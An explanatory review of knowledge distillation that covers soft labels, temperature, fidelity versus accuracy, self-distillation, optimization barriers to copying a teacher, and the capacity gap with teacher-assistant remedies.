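# Does knowledge distillation work? What student models copy from their teachers and what they miss

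## What is a student supposed to copy, and how is copying measured?

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large network or an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. These teachers are accurate, but they are slow and need a lot of computation to run. The student is usually smaller, in the hope that it will keep most of the teacher's accuracy with much less computation.

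The idea goes back to *Model Compression* (Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006). *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes the procedure. The large model scores unlabelled data, and a small model then trains on those scores instead of the original labels. Some of the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles they imitated, and often they were just as accurate.

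Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wrote that people tend to identify a trained network's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could hold the same knowledge. They proposed to treat knowledge as the "mapping from input vectors to output vectors", which any sufficiently flexible network could in principle carry. Under this definition, a student that has acquired the teacher's knowledge should give the same outputs as the teacher, including on inputs that were in neither model's training data.

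### Logits, temperature and soft labels

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Distillation adds a temperature T, which divides the logits first:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures shrink the differences between logits and spread the probability over more answers.

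Suppose a teacher receives a photograph of a dog and produces logits of 6 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car". At temperature 1 the probabilities are about (0.95, 0.05, 0.00), and at temperature 4 they are about (0.59, 0.28, 0.13). A human label would be (1, 0, 0). The teacher's full distribution, used as a training target, is called a soft label. Unlike the human label, it shows that this dog looks much more like a cat than like a car. At temperature 1 the probabilities of the wrong answers are small, and "car" gets only about a quarter of one percent. Raising the temperature to 4 makes both wrong answers matter more in training, but it adds no information, because anyone with the exact probabilities at temperature 1 could compute those at temperature 4.

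The usual loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has two parts:

L = α · H(y, q(1)) + (1 − α) · T² · H(p(T), q(T))

H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target a is smallest when b equals a. The true label is y, the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The label term, weighted by α, is ordinary supervised training. The teacher term rewards the student for matching the softened teacher, with both models at the same temperature. After training, the student runs at temperature 1. (Some papers attach α to the teacher term instead, so a value of 0.9 can mean opposite things.)

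The factor T² keeps the balance between the two loss terms about the same when an experimenter changes the temperature. The gradient of the soft cross-entropy with respect to a student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and at high temperature qᵢ − pᵢ itself shrinks roughly as 1/T because both distributions flatten out. Without the factor, the teacher term's gradient would therefore shrink roughly as 1/T².

A higher temperature gives the student more incentive to match the teacher's low logits. Suppose a student has logits (6, 3, −3), which are correct except that the logit for "car" is three too low. This mistake raises the teacher term above its minimum by only 0.005 at temperature 1, but by 0.43 at temperature 4 with the T² factor included. Hinton and colleagues showed that, at very high temperatures, the teacher term approaches the squared difference between the two models' logits, once each set has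 been shifted to average zero. Whether this helps depends on the student. Very low logits may be mostly noise, since the teacher's own training barely constrained them. On handwritten digits, a student with 300 or more units in each of its two layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while one with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

When the teacher is wrong, the true label conflicts with the soft label, so the label term pushes the student away from its teacher. Hinton and colleagues gave the labels considerably less weight than the teacher but kept them, because a small student cannot match the soft labels exactly and it helps if its deviations lean towards the right answer. This makes sense if the goal is accuracy, but it makes copying harder to study, so Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) set α to zero in the main experiments of *Does Knowledge Distillation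 Really Work?*

### What soft labels can carry

Early results seemed to support the claim that distillation transfers knowledge. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the digit test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on labels alone and 74 when the large network's soft labels were added. They then removed every 3 from the distillation data, the inputs on which the student trains to match the teacher. The student could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits. After one adjustment to its overall tendency to answer "3", the student classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. The adjustment was tuned on the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat, but a network with no information about 3s could not have come close to it.

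*Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on the same work, gives an information-theoretic reason. A hard label among N answers supplies at most log N bits of constraint on the function being learned, and a soft label supplies much more. In their speech example, the accuracy of a model given 3% of the training data peaked at 44.5% of audio frames with hard labels and reached 57.0% with soft labels added. The teacher's accuracy was 58.9%.

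Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found the same pattern more widely. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student trained on the labels of a tenth of the images reached 35.4% accuracy. Distillation added 25.5 points, while softening the labels evenly, without a teacher, added 0.4. Using only the teacher's top answer gave a smaller gain than using its full soft labels. With the full dataset, the benefit of distillation fell to 2.1 points. In these comparisons the teacher had trained on all of the data, so its soft labels also carried some information about images the student never received, which may explain part of the large gains.

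### Fidelity and generalization

These results all measure accuracy. They are evidence that something useful passes from teacher to student, but they do not measure how closely the student resembles the teacher. Stanton and colleagues distinguish fidelity from generalization. Fidelity is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, right or wrong. Generalization is how well a model predicts the true answers on unseen data from the same distribution. Ba and Caruana describe a perfect mimic as making "exactly the same predictions and mistakes" as the original.

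*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes two errors, the student's distance from the teacher and its distance from the truth. The difference between them equals the teacher's error, adjusted by a term for how the student's departures from the teacher align with the teacher's mistakes. By this measure, a student can beat its teacher only if its departures tend to be in the direction of the truth.

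Two measures of fidelity are standard. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. (Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, report its complement, the share on which they differ.) Average predictive KL divergence compares the whole distributions. For one input it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

with p the teacher's probabilities and q the student's, and the measure is the mean of this over the test set. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for an answer the teacher considers possible goes to zero.

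Agreement on the top answer and KL divergence can give conflicting results. If the teacher gives the dog picture (0.95, 0.05, 0.00) and a student gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), their top answers agree, but the divergence is 0.72. If one model is at 51 to 49 and the other at 49 to 51, their top answers disagree, but the divergence is below 0.001. Agreement is easier to interpret, but KL divergence is closer to what the loss trains. Distillation usually brings the student closer to the teacher as measured by KL divergence. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which studied networks that classify sprays of particles from colliders, distillation lowered the divergence for all 30 pairs of teacher and student, by more than half on average.

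### Why raw agreement misleads

When two models are only moderately accurate, we can infer little from their accuracies alone about how often they agree. If each is right on 70% of inputs and their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on the 60% where one of them is wrong and agree on only 40%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, gives the general rule that the share of inputs both models get right is at least the sum of their accuracies minus one.

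Two highly accurate models must agree on most inputs, even if neither copied the other. If each is 95% accurate, both are right, and therefore give the same answer, on at least 90% of inputs.

Stanton and colleagues show how raw agreement can mislead, using three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. On at least 40% of all inputs, the weakest model is wrong and the strongest is right, so the two agree on at most 60%. The middle model and the strongest are both right on at least 70%, so they agree at least that often. The 75% model therefore looks like the better distillation of the 95% model, although neither weaker model was distilled from it.

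One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models with accuracies a and b make mistakes independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of inputs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates this share as 90.5% for two models at 95%. Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), is the observed agreement minus this expected share, divided by the excess that perfect agreement would give. The correction is incomplete because, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, two models of very different accuracy cannot score high. For a 95% teacher and a 75% student, the score cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the student repeats every one of the teacher's errors.

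A better remedy is a control experiment, which Stanton and colleagues ran. They distilled one student, s, from teacher t and another, s′, by the same procedure from an independently trained teacher, then measured how well each student agreed with t. Any agreement between s′ and t comes from shared data, shared architecture and general competence, so only the extra agreement between s and t counts as copying t in particular. In their experiments, s′ often agreed with t nearly as well as s did.

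*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) shows why measuring copying requires a trained control rather than a formula. The control is a network that starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on the labels in a different order, without access to the teacher's outputs. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection, the control disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and the distilled student disagreed on 15.1%. Almost none of the student's 85% agreement with the teacher therefore came from copying, although without the control it would have looked like respectable copying.

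Shared competence doesn't explain this agreement either. Both models were right on only about 60% of the images, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 24% without any distillation. A correction that assumes independent mistakes would have attributed that overlap to copying. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained the teacher on more heavily altered images, the control's disagreement with the teacher was 19.6% and the distilled student's was 13.6%. The six-point difference is a fair estimate of what the teacher's outputs contributed.

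### Self-distillation as a test case

A student may fail to match its teacher because it is too small. Self-distillation rules out this explanation. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so at least one setting of its weights, the teacher's own, would make it a perfect copy.

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students of this kind and found that they often beat their teachers. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 18.25% error produced a student with 16.95% error, even though the student was trained only to match the teacher's outputs. Some of the largest networks got slightly worse on the easier CIFAR-10, but improvement was common enough to be puzzling.

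The student cannot have matched the teacher exactly, because an exact copy would have made the same predictions and so had the same error. Their error rates differ by 1.30 points, so the two models disagree on at least 1.30% of test images, and probably on more, since some disagreements cancel out in the total. Equal accuracy, however, would not have shown that the student was a copy. An exact copy could not have been more accurate than the teacher, so the student's improvement here depends on imperfect copying.

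Furlanello and colleagues also asked how much of the gain came from the similarities between classes that soft labels are supposed to reveal. They kept the teacher's top probability and shuffled the rest among the wrong answers, so a picture of a dog might now have a higher probability for "car" than for "cat". The student still had a lower error rate than its teacher, at 17.84%. About a third of the gain remained in this network, and more in the largest one they tried. A better student is therefore weak evidence even for the transfer of "dark knowledge", the information in the wrong-answer probabilities.

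### When the teacher writes text

A language model also classifies at each step of writing, giving every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss above can therefore be applied to each token. Furlanello and colleagues did this with two small language models, and both improved.

Matching the teacher's probabilities, however, requires access to them and, in the simplest form, a shared vocabulary. Much distillation of language models needs neither, because the student trains on the teacher's responses to a set of prompts with ordinary cross-entropy, as if people had written them. At each position, the student's target is one sampled token instead of a distribution. If the teacher's probabilities for the dog picture were next-token probabilities, "car" would be sampled about once in 425 draws. At temperature 1, the two methods have the same target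 over enough draws, but a training set typically contains only one or a few responses per prompt.

Generated text also makes fidelity harder to define, since two responses can differ in every word and mean the same thing. *EGAD* (2026) scores how similar in meaning the student's and teacher's outputs are. *ResOPD* (2026) trains the student on its own text under the teacher's guidance and tracks how improbable that text is according to the teacher's probabilities. The figure fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 nats (units of log-probability) per token over training, but a student that produced only the teacher's most predictable phrases would also get a low figure while losing most of the teacher's variety.

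A teacher that samples its output can give different answers to the same input, so *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) runs the teacher again on the same inputs and divides the student's agreement with the teacher by the teacher's agreement with its own earlier choices. If a teacher picks option A 70% of the time and option B 30%, two of its draws match only 58% of the time. A student that always picks A would match the teacher 70% of the time, more often than the teacher matches itself.

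## Why does a student fail to match a teacher it could match?

On an easy task, a student can copy its teacher almost perfectly. Stanton and colleagues trained a teacher, the small early image network LeNet-5, on only 200 pictures from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They used so few because a network trained on all of MNIST is more than 99% accurate and has few mistakes to copy. An identical network then learned to match the teacher on the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 700,000 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, student and teacher gave the same top answer on more than 99% of test images. The teacher was only 84% to 86% accurate, so the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes. The student was no more accurate than the teacher, apart from random variation between runs.

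The same procedure worked much less well on CIFAR-100. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a common image-network design with 56 layers. No more public data from the same distribution existed, so Stanton and colleagues enlarged the distillation data with synthetic images from a generative model. The extra images raised the student's agreement with its teacher on test data, but agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest set. With few images the student was more accurate than its teacher, but it lost this advantage as its predictions came closer to the teacher's.

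When Stanton and colleagues replaced the single teacher with an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, though the gain in accuracy was slight. The supplement tests ensembles of up to 12 networks and finds that larger ones were easier for a single network to imitate, perhaps because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely answers. The student's accuracy hardly improved beyond four networks, although the teacher's accuracy and the agreement between teacher and student kept rising.

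### Size, architecture and dataset

The student's size cannot be the main problem, since agreement is low even in self-distillation. Doubling the depth of a student that was copying an ensemble raised agreement by only 2 to 3 points. The problem is not specific to ResNets either, since agreement never exceeded 85% with VGG-16, an older image network. Adding the true labels to the loss with a small weight helped slightly with ensemble teachers, but larger weights mostly lowered both accuracy and agreement.

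Stanton and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a larger dataset of photographs, and IMDB film reviews, which the model must classify as positive or negative.

| Task | Networks in teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

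In the first row, the teacher and student differ by half a point in accuracy but give different answers on 14.5% of the images. The IMDB figures are less impressive than they look because, with only two possible answers, two models of these accuracies would agree on about 68% of reviews even if their mistakes were independent.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

Many functions can give the same outputs on 50,000 training images but differ elsewhere. The distillation data may therefore not determine which function the student should learn, a problem Stanton and colleagues call identifiability. If this were the main obstacle, more varied images should help a lot.

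They tested this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. In distillation the teacher can label each altered copy, so even a badly distorted image has a valid target. The teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks. At a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images when the only augmentations were small shifts and horizontal flips. The best policy at that temperature was mixup, which blends pairs of images and raised agreement to 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers made the student worse on every measure.

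Changing the temperature had a larger effect than any of these. With shifts and flips alone, agreement was below 80% at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 4 increased agreement more than adding mixup afterwards did, even though it added no images. A shortage of teacher labels is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of low agreement.

Perhaps the student needs different images rather than more of them. Students usually train on the same images as their teachers. A ResNet-56 teacher fits its training images almost perfectly and with high confidence, so its outputs on them may be a poor guide to its outputs on new images. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained the teachers on one half. One student learned from the teachers' outputs on that half, another from their outputs on the unseen half, and a third from both.

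The student trained on the unseen half agreed with the teacher more often on test images, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was less accurate than the student trained on the teacher's half. This is probably because the teacher's top answers on its own training images are nearly all correct, so the student trained on those images was effectively learning the true labels, while the targets for the unseen half included the teacher's mistakes. The student trained on both halves had the best results, but its agreement with the teacher still reached only about 85%.

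### Does the student match the teacher on the distillation data?

Stanton and colleagues next measured agreement on the student's training images. With ordinary shifts and flips, a ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly there. Its disagreements on test images must therefore arise because the training data didn't determine the teacher's predictions on new images.

Larger distillation sets lowered the student's agreement with its teacher on the distillation data. With 50,000 synthetic images, it fell to 95%, even though agreement on test images rose. Rotations, vertical flips and colour changes each lowered agreement on the distillation data to between 80% and 90%, and in self-distillation the three together lowered it to about 60%. The student with all three still agreed with its teacher on test images more often than some students that had fitted their distillation data better.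 More varied data narrows down the function that the student should learn, but it also makes the training problem harder, so the student no longer matches its teacher as closely on the distillation data.

Lanzillotta and colleagues saw the same effect with much more data. Using a synthetic extension of CIFAR-10 with about six million images, they trained students on up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had seen. As the data grew, the gap between student-teacher agreement on training images and on test images shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. Both approached the same value, which was below 100% even when the student was larger than the teacher. At that point more data of the same kind cannot help, because the student matches the teacher no better on images it has trained on than on new ones. They warn that they had not tuned their training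 settings, which suited the small networks especially badly.

### Starting near the teacher

To find out why students fail on their own training data, Stanton and colleagues studied ResNet-20, a smaller network that could not match its teacher even with shifts and flips. ResNets normally use batch normalization, which stores statistics from training, so two networks with identical weights can give different outputs. The researchers first replaced it with layer normalization, which stores no statistics, so that a student with the teacher's weights would match the teacher exactly.

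After 300 epochs (passes through the data), the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, many times the usual length, it agreed on 83.3%. Only about 2 points of that gain came after epoch 1,000, so even if that rate held steady, the student would need tens of thousands of epochs to get close to 100%. Replacing the optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered agreement.

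They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_start = w · θ_teacher + (1 − w) · θ_random

When w was 0.25 or below, the student's loss ended well above the minimum, and the student still disagreed substantially with the teacher. When w was 0.375, the loss reached its minimum and agreement was nearly 100%. Training moves downhill in small steps, so it tends to end in a low region, or basin, of the loss surface near where it started. In plots of the surface, students with low w ended in a different and worse basin than the teacher's.

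This is strong evidence that the mismatch in this network comes from optimization. The student could represent the teacher's function, but the optimizer found it only from a nearby starting point, not from a random one. The experiment doesn't offer a practical remedy, because anyone who has the teacher's final weights and the same architecture can copy the weights.

Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights would be easier to arrange, but it did not bring the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. Over ten runs, test agreement averaged 77.1% from the teacher's initial weights and 77.2% from fresh random ones, with average KL divergences of 0.838 and 0.836. The shared start did make the networks' internal activations slightly more similar. Mason-Williams and colleagues also started self-distilled students from the teacher's initial weights, and this did not ensure close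 copying either.

The results on temperature conflict. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced copying, but Stanton and colleagues found that it increased agreement with the teacher on test data. One possible reason is that the loss in the Mason-Williams paper omits the factor T², so a higher temperature also weakens the teacher term relative to the labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered agreement on training images but made students more accurate.

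### Why imperfect copying can improve accuracy

A student that ends in a worse basin for copying often makes predictions that are no worse. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*. They compared teacher and student one example at a time in more than 20 image and text settings, and found that the student's departures followed a pattern, which in most settings was to exaggerate the teacher's confidence. On image tasks, when the teacher gave its top answer a low probability, the student tended to give that answer an even lower one. On most language tasks, the student was even more confident where the teacher was already confident. The exaggeration also appeared in self-distillation, and often on the training data.

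They trace the benefit to gradient descent, which learns some patterns in the data faster than others. In linear regression, the effect can be calculated exactly. The data vary along several independent directions, and an eigenvalue λ measures how much they vary along each one. After training for time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of what the data contain along that direction. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, so the fraction it learns of the original data is the teacher's fraction multiplied by the fraction the student learns of those outputs.

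Suppose both models train for time 5, on data with one strong direction (λ = 1) and one weak one (λ = 0.1). The teacher learns 99% of the strong direction and 39% of the weak one, while the student learns 99% and 15%. If the weak direction is mostly noise, the student has missed little of value and may predict better than its teacher, but it will do worse if that direction contains useful information.

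Nagarajan and colleagues observed a similar bias in small neural networks. But the linear case cannot explain everything that Stanton and colleagues found. A linear regression loss has no separate basins, and with enough training the student would converge to its teacher.

### Can patience close the gap?

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues argue in *Knowledge distillation* (2021) that distillation works well if done properly. To save computation, many practitioners record the teacher's output once for each image, then train the student on altered versions of that image. Beyer and colleagues instead gave both models the same crop of every image, added aggressive mixup, and trained for much longer than usual. Their teacher was a large ResNet with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and their student was a ResNet-50 that needed about a tenth of the computation to run.

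The student's accuracy rose from 80.30% after 300 epochs to 81.54% after 1,200, 82.18% after 4,800 and 82.31% after 9,600. But a student trained on recorded teacher outputs began to overfit after about 600 epochs. On a set of only 1,020 flower photographs, students trained on recorded outputs reached a much lower training loss but were less accurate on new images. The recorded targets were easier to fit but constrained the student's function less.

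Their results also support the view that optimization is a bottleneck. With Shampoo, a more sophisticated optimizer, the student reached the same accuracy in 1,200 epochs as it did with Adam in 4,800. Starting from a pretrained ResNet-50 raised accuracy by more than 2 points in short runs, but the advantage had disappeared by 1,200 epochs.

Beyer and colleagues describe their method as matching the teacher's function, but they evaluate the student only by its accuracy. Two models with accuracies of 82.31% and 83.0% could agree on anywhere from 65.3% to 99.3% of images. In the ImageNet self-distillation result above, the two models had almost the same accuracy but disagreed on about one image in seven.

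Stanton and colleagues tested much of the same advice, including identical images, mixup and longer training, and found that it raised accuracy but left a large difference between the student's and teacher's predictions. However, their longest run used a small network and about 250 million image presentations, compared with about 12 billion in Beyer and colleagues' longest run. The ResNet-50 may well have come closer to its teacher than any of the CIFAR-100 students did, but accuracy alone can't show how close.

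### When does closer copying help?

A perfect copy would have the teacher's accuracy, so closer copying should tend to help a student that is less accurate than its teacher and hurt one that is more accurate. The main CIFAR-100 results fit this pattern. The self-distilled student started out more accurate than its teacher, while the ensemble's student stayed less accurate than the ensemble. The pattern doesn't always hold, because accuracy also depends on which of the teacher's predictions the student copies. In the split-dataset experiment, the student that copied the ensemble less closely was more accurate.

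The tendency should be strongest when data are scarce, because a student trained on few labels is far less accurate than a teacher trained on many. Lanzillotta and colleagues found this. Across several datasets and amounts of data, the students that gained the most accuracy from distillation, compared with students trained on labels alone, also gained the most agreement with the teacher. They conclude that closer agreement with the teacher accompanies most of the benefit, although students neither need nor reach perfect agreement.

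Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a student much less accurate than its teacher can't agree with it on every image. In the CIFAR-100 experiment where students trained on a tenth of the images, the teacher was about 74% accurate. The student trained on labels could agree with it on at most 61% of test images, while the distilled student, which was much more accurate, could agree on up to 86%. Anything that improved the student's accuracy this much would also have raised the limit on agreement.

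The picture is less clear for language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger ones and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as the students grew. These are the figures for the Qwen-2.5 family:

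| Student parameters | Gain in mathematics | Gain in commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| 3 billion | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion | 0.2% | 1.9% |

If these gains came from copying the teacher more closely, performance should rise with agreement. On the six mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was always negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, though only two of the correlations were statistically significant. On the eight commonsense tasks, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. Ramesh and colleagues also compared the wording of the students' written reasoning with the teacher's. On mathematics, this similarity had no significant correlation with performance.

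These correlations don't isolate the effect of copying, because the students also differed in size and training method, and larger students agreed with their teachers less. Although closer agreement does not reliably predict a better student, the student does need an informative teacher. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to the logits of a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the mathematics score of its 0.5-billion-parameter student fell from 55.87% to 5.85%.

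A faithful student can also do badly because its teacher lacks something that the task requires. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* analyses this case with small two-layer networks. The correct answer depends partly on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so the strength of this factor does not affect its training. The paper proves that, as the factor grows stronger, the student's distance from the truth increases while its distance from the teacher stays exactly the same. Making the student larger barely changed the difference between the two distances.

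This model is deliberately simple, and the student receives no information about the missing factor. Something similar can happen in practice. Ramesh and colleagues found that a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on the task could lower its student's performance by up to 40%. The misspecification paper recommends a better teacher when the student copies well but performs badly, and a larger student when it copies badly. But the self-distillation experiments show that a student can copy badly even when it is large enough.

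Agreement can also mislead in on-policy distillation, a common method for recent open-weight models in which the student trains on its own text under the teacher's guidance. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes how a student can bring its divergence from the teacher close to zero by repeating itself. Once a response starts to repeat, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the two models agree on almost every token even though the response is useless.

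## Why can a stronger teacher produce a worse student?

In self-distillation, students copy their teachers poorly even though the two are the same size. Most practical students have the added difficulty of being much smaller than their teachers. Beyond some point, a larger, more accurate teacher often produces a worse student, even though it should provide better targets. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

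Cho and Hariharan found it on ImageNet, where the student was ResNet-18, an 18-layer network.

| Teacher | Teacher error | Student error, ordinary distillation | Student error, distillation ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet-34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.69% | – | 29.45% |

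With ordinary distillation, every teacher produced a less accurate student than training on labels alone, and the most accurate teacher produced the least accurate student. The differences are small. The students of the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 teachers are 0.38 points apart, or about 190 of the 50,000 test images, and the paper reports no repeated runs for ImageNet. However, larger teachers also produced worse students at a temperature of 20.

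Cho and Hariharan found that distillation helped on CIFAR-10, but the largest teachers helped less than smaller ones. They ran each experiment five times. A 16-layer student with 0.17 million parameters had 8.75% error when trained on labels. A teacher twice as wide as the student lowered this to 7.61%. A teacher eight times as wide was more accurate than the narrower teacher, but lowered the student's error only to 8.03%.

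### Is the student too small to copy?

Cho and Hariharan considered whether the student copies a large teacher well but gains no accuracy from doing so, or is too small to copy it. They favoured the second explanation because students disagreed more with larger teachers. A 28-layer student gave a different top answer from its teacher on 4.05% of CIFAR-10 test images when the teacher was three times as wide, and on 4.81% when it was eight times as wide.

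Their results on training images fit this explanation less well. A student too small to copy its teacher should have failed on these images too, but the same student disagreed with each of its four teachers on only 0.23% to 0.31% of them. The 16-layer student disagreed more often, on 1.7% to 1.9%, but no more with the widest teacher than with the narrowest. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it compares only the models' top answers. Student and teacher had also both learned the training labels, so they would mostly have agreed without any copying.

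The distillation loss on ImageNet, which compares the full soft labels, is also ambiguous. On training images it was 2.92 with the ResNet-18 teacher, 1.36 with ResNet-34 and 1.55 with ResNet-50. The student with the smallest teacher matched its teacher least closely, yet it was the best of the three students. When Cho and Hariharan ended distillation early, the loss rose with the teacher's size, from 2.23 to 2.66. Their experiments show that students depart further from large teachers on new images, but they don't show that the students are too small to fit those teachers.

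### Two kinds of early stopping

On ImageNet, distillation raised the student's accuracy early in training but lowered it later. Cho and Hariharan suggest that a small student cannot fit both the labels and the teacher's outputs, and eventually matches the teacher more closely while becoming less accurate. They therefore drop the teacher term from the loss partway through and finish training on labels alone. As the table shows, every student then did better than one trained only on labels, though larger teachers still produced slightly worse students.

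They also shortened the teacher's training. The widest CIFAR-10 teacher normally trained for 200 epochs. When it trained for only 65, its error rose from 4.41% to 5.27%, but its student's error fell from 8.03% to 7.48%. With a 35-epoch teacher, the student's error was 7.78%. The teacher's size was the same throughout, so size alone cannot explain why the fully trained version produced a worse student.

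On ImageNet the benefit was smaller. Shortening the ResNet-50 teacher's training lowered the student's error from 29.35% to 29.05%, about the same as with a fully trained ResNet-18 teacher. In these experiments, early stopping mostly made a large teacher as effective as a small one.

### Teacher assistants

*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) describes three effects of making a teacher larger. The teacher's predictions become more accurate, which helps the student. But its function becomes harder to copy, and its soft labels become more confident, so they carry less information beyond the top answer. The paper argues that as the teacher grows, the gain in accuracy matters most at first, but the two harmful effects eventually outweigh it.

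Their remedy is a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size. The teacher trains the assistant by distillation, and the assistant then trains the student. For example, a teacher with ten convolutional layers might train a four-layer assistant, which then trains a two-layer student. These are the student's accuracies:

| Student and dataset | Labels only | Direct distillation | With assistant |
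|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 70.16% | 72.57% | 73.51% |
| 2-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 41.09% | 44.57% | 44.92% |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 88.52% | 88.65% | 88.98% |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 61.37% | 61.41% | 61.82% |
| ResNet-14, ImageNet | 65.20% | 66.60% | 67.36% |

The assistant raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over direct distillation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest choosing an assistant whose accuracy, rather than size, is about halfway between the student's and the teacher's. This is why a four-layer assistant worked better than a six-layer one between a two-layer student and a ten-layer teacher. They also write that an assistant of any size helps, but in their own CIFAR-100 results, an eight-layer assistant gave 44.28% accuracy, slightly less than direct distillation.

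Longer chains are possible too, such as ten layers to eight, six, four and two. The full chain did best for the two-layer student, though chains of different lengths gave similar results. The appendix includes a proof that the full chain is always optimal, but the proof assumes that every added assistant helps.

The theoretical argument for assistants uses a standard bound on learning error:

error ≤ O(C / n^r) + ε

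Here C measures the capacity of the learning network, n is the number of examples, and ε is the error that remains because the network cannot represent its target exactly. The exponent r lies between ½ and 1 and is lower for harder targets. Copying a much larger teacher is one hard step with a low r, which an assistant replaces with two easier steps, each with a higher r.

Suppose the assistant raises r from 0.5 to 0.6 with 50,000 examples. Each step's first term is then about a third of its value at r = 0.5, but there are now two steps, and the assistant has a larger capacity C than the student. The sum of the first terms falls only if the assistant's capacity is less than about twice the student's. With unlimited data, the sum falls whatever the assistant's capacity, and Mirzadeh and colleagues analyse that case. They also assume that splitting the step does not increase the total ε. Even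 then, the argument compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

### Conflicting results on assistants

Cho and Hariharan had tried the same idea on CIFAR-10 without success. Distilling from a large network to a medium one and then to a small one gave the small network 7.99% error, compared with 8.03% when it learned directly from the large network. The small network did better, with 7.68% error, when it learned from a medium network trained only on labels.

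One difference is how strong the students were. Cho and Hariharan's student was about 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 without distillation, while Mirzadeh and colleagues' two-layer student was about 70% accurate and gained the most from an assistant. Assistants may therefore be most useful for very weak students.

The papers also measured their results differently. Mirzadeh and colleagues searched over temperatures and loss weights, ran 120 trials for each experiment, and reported the best test accuracy without a measure of spread. A gain of 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 is 33 test images, so some of their smaller gains may be due to chance. Cho and Hariharan used fixed settings and reported standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.26 points over five runs. Their comparison isn't decisive either, because the difference between 7.99% and 7.68% is only about twice its standard error.

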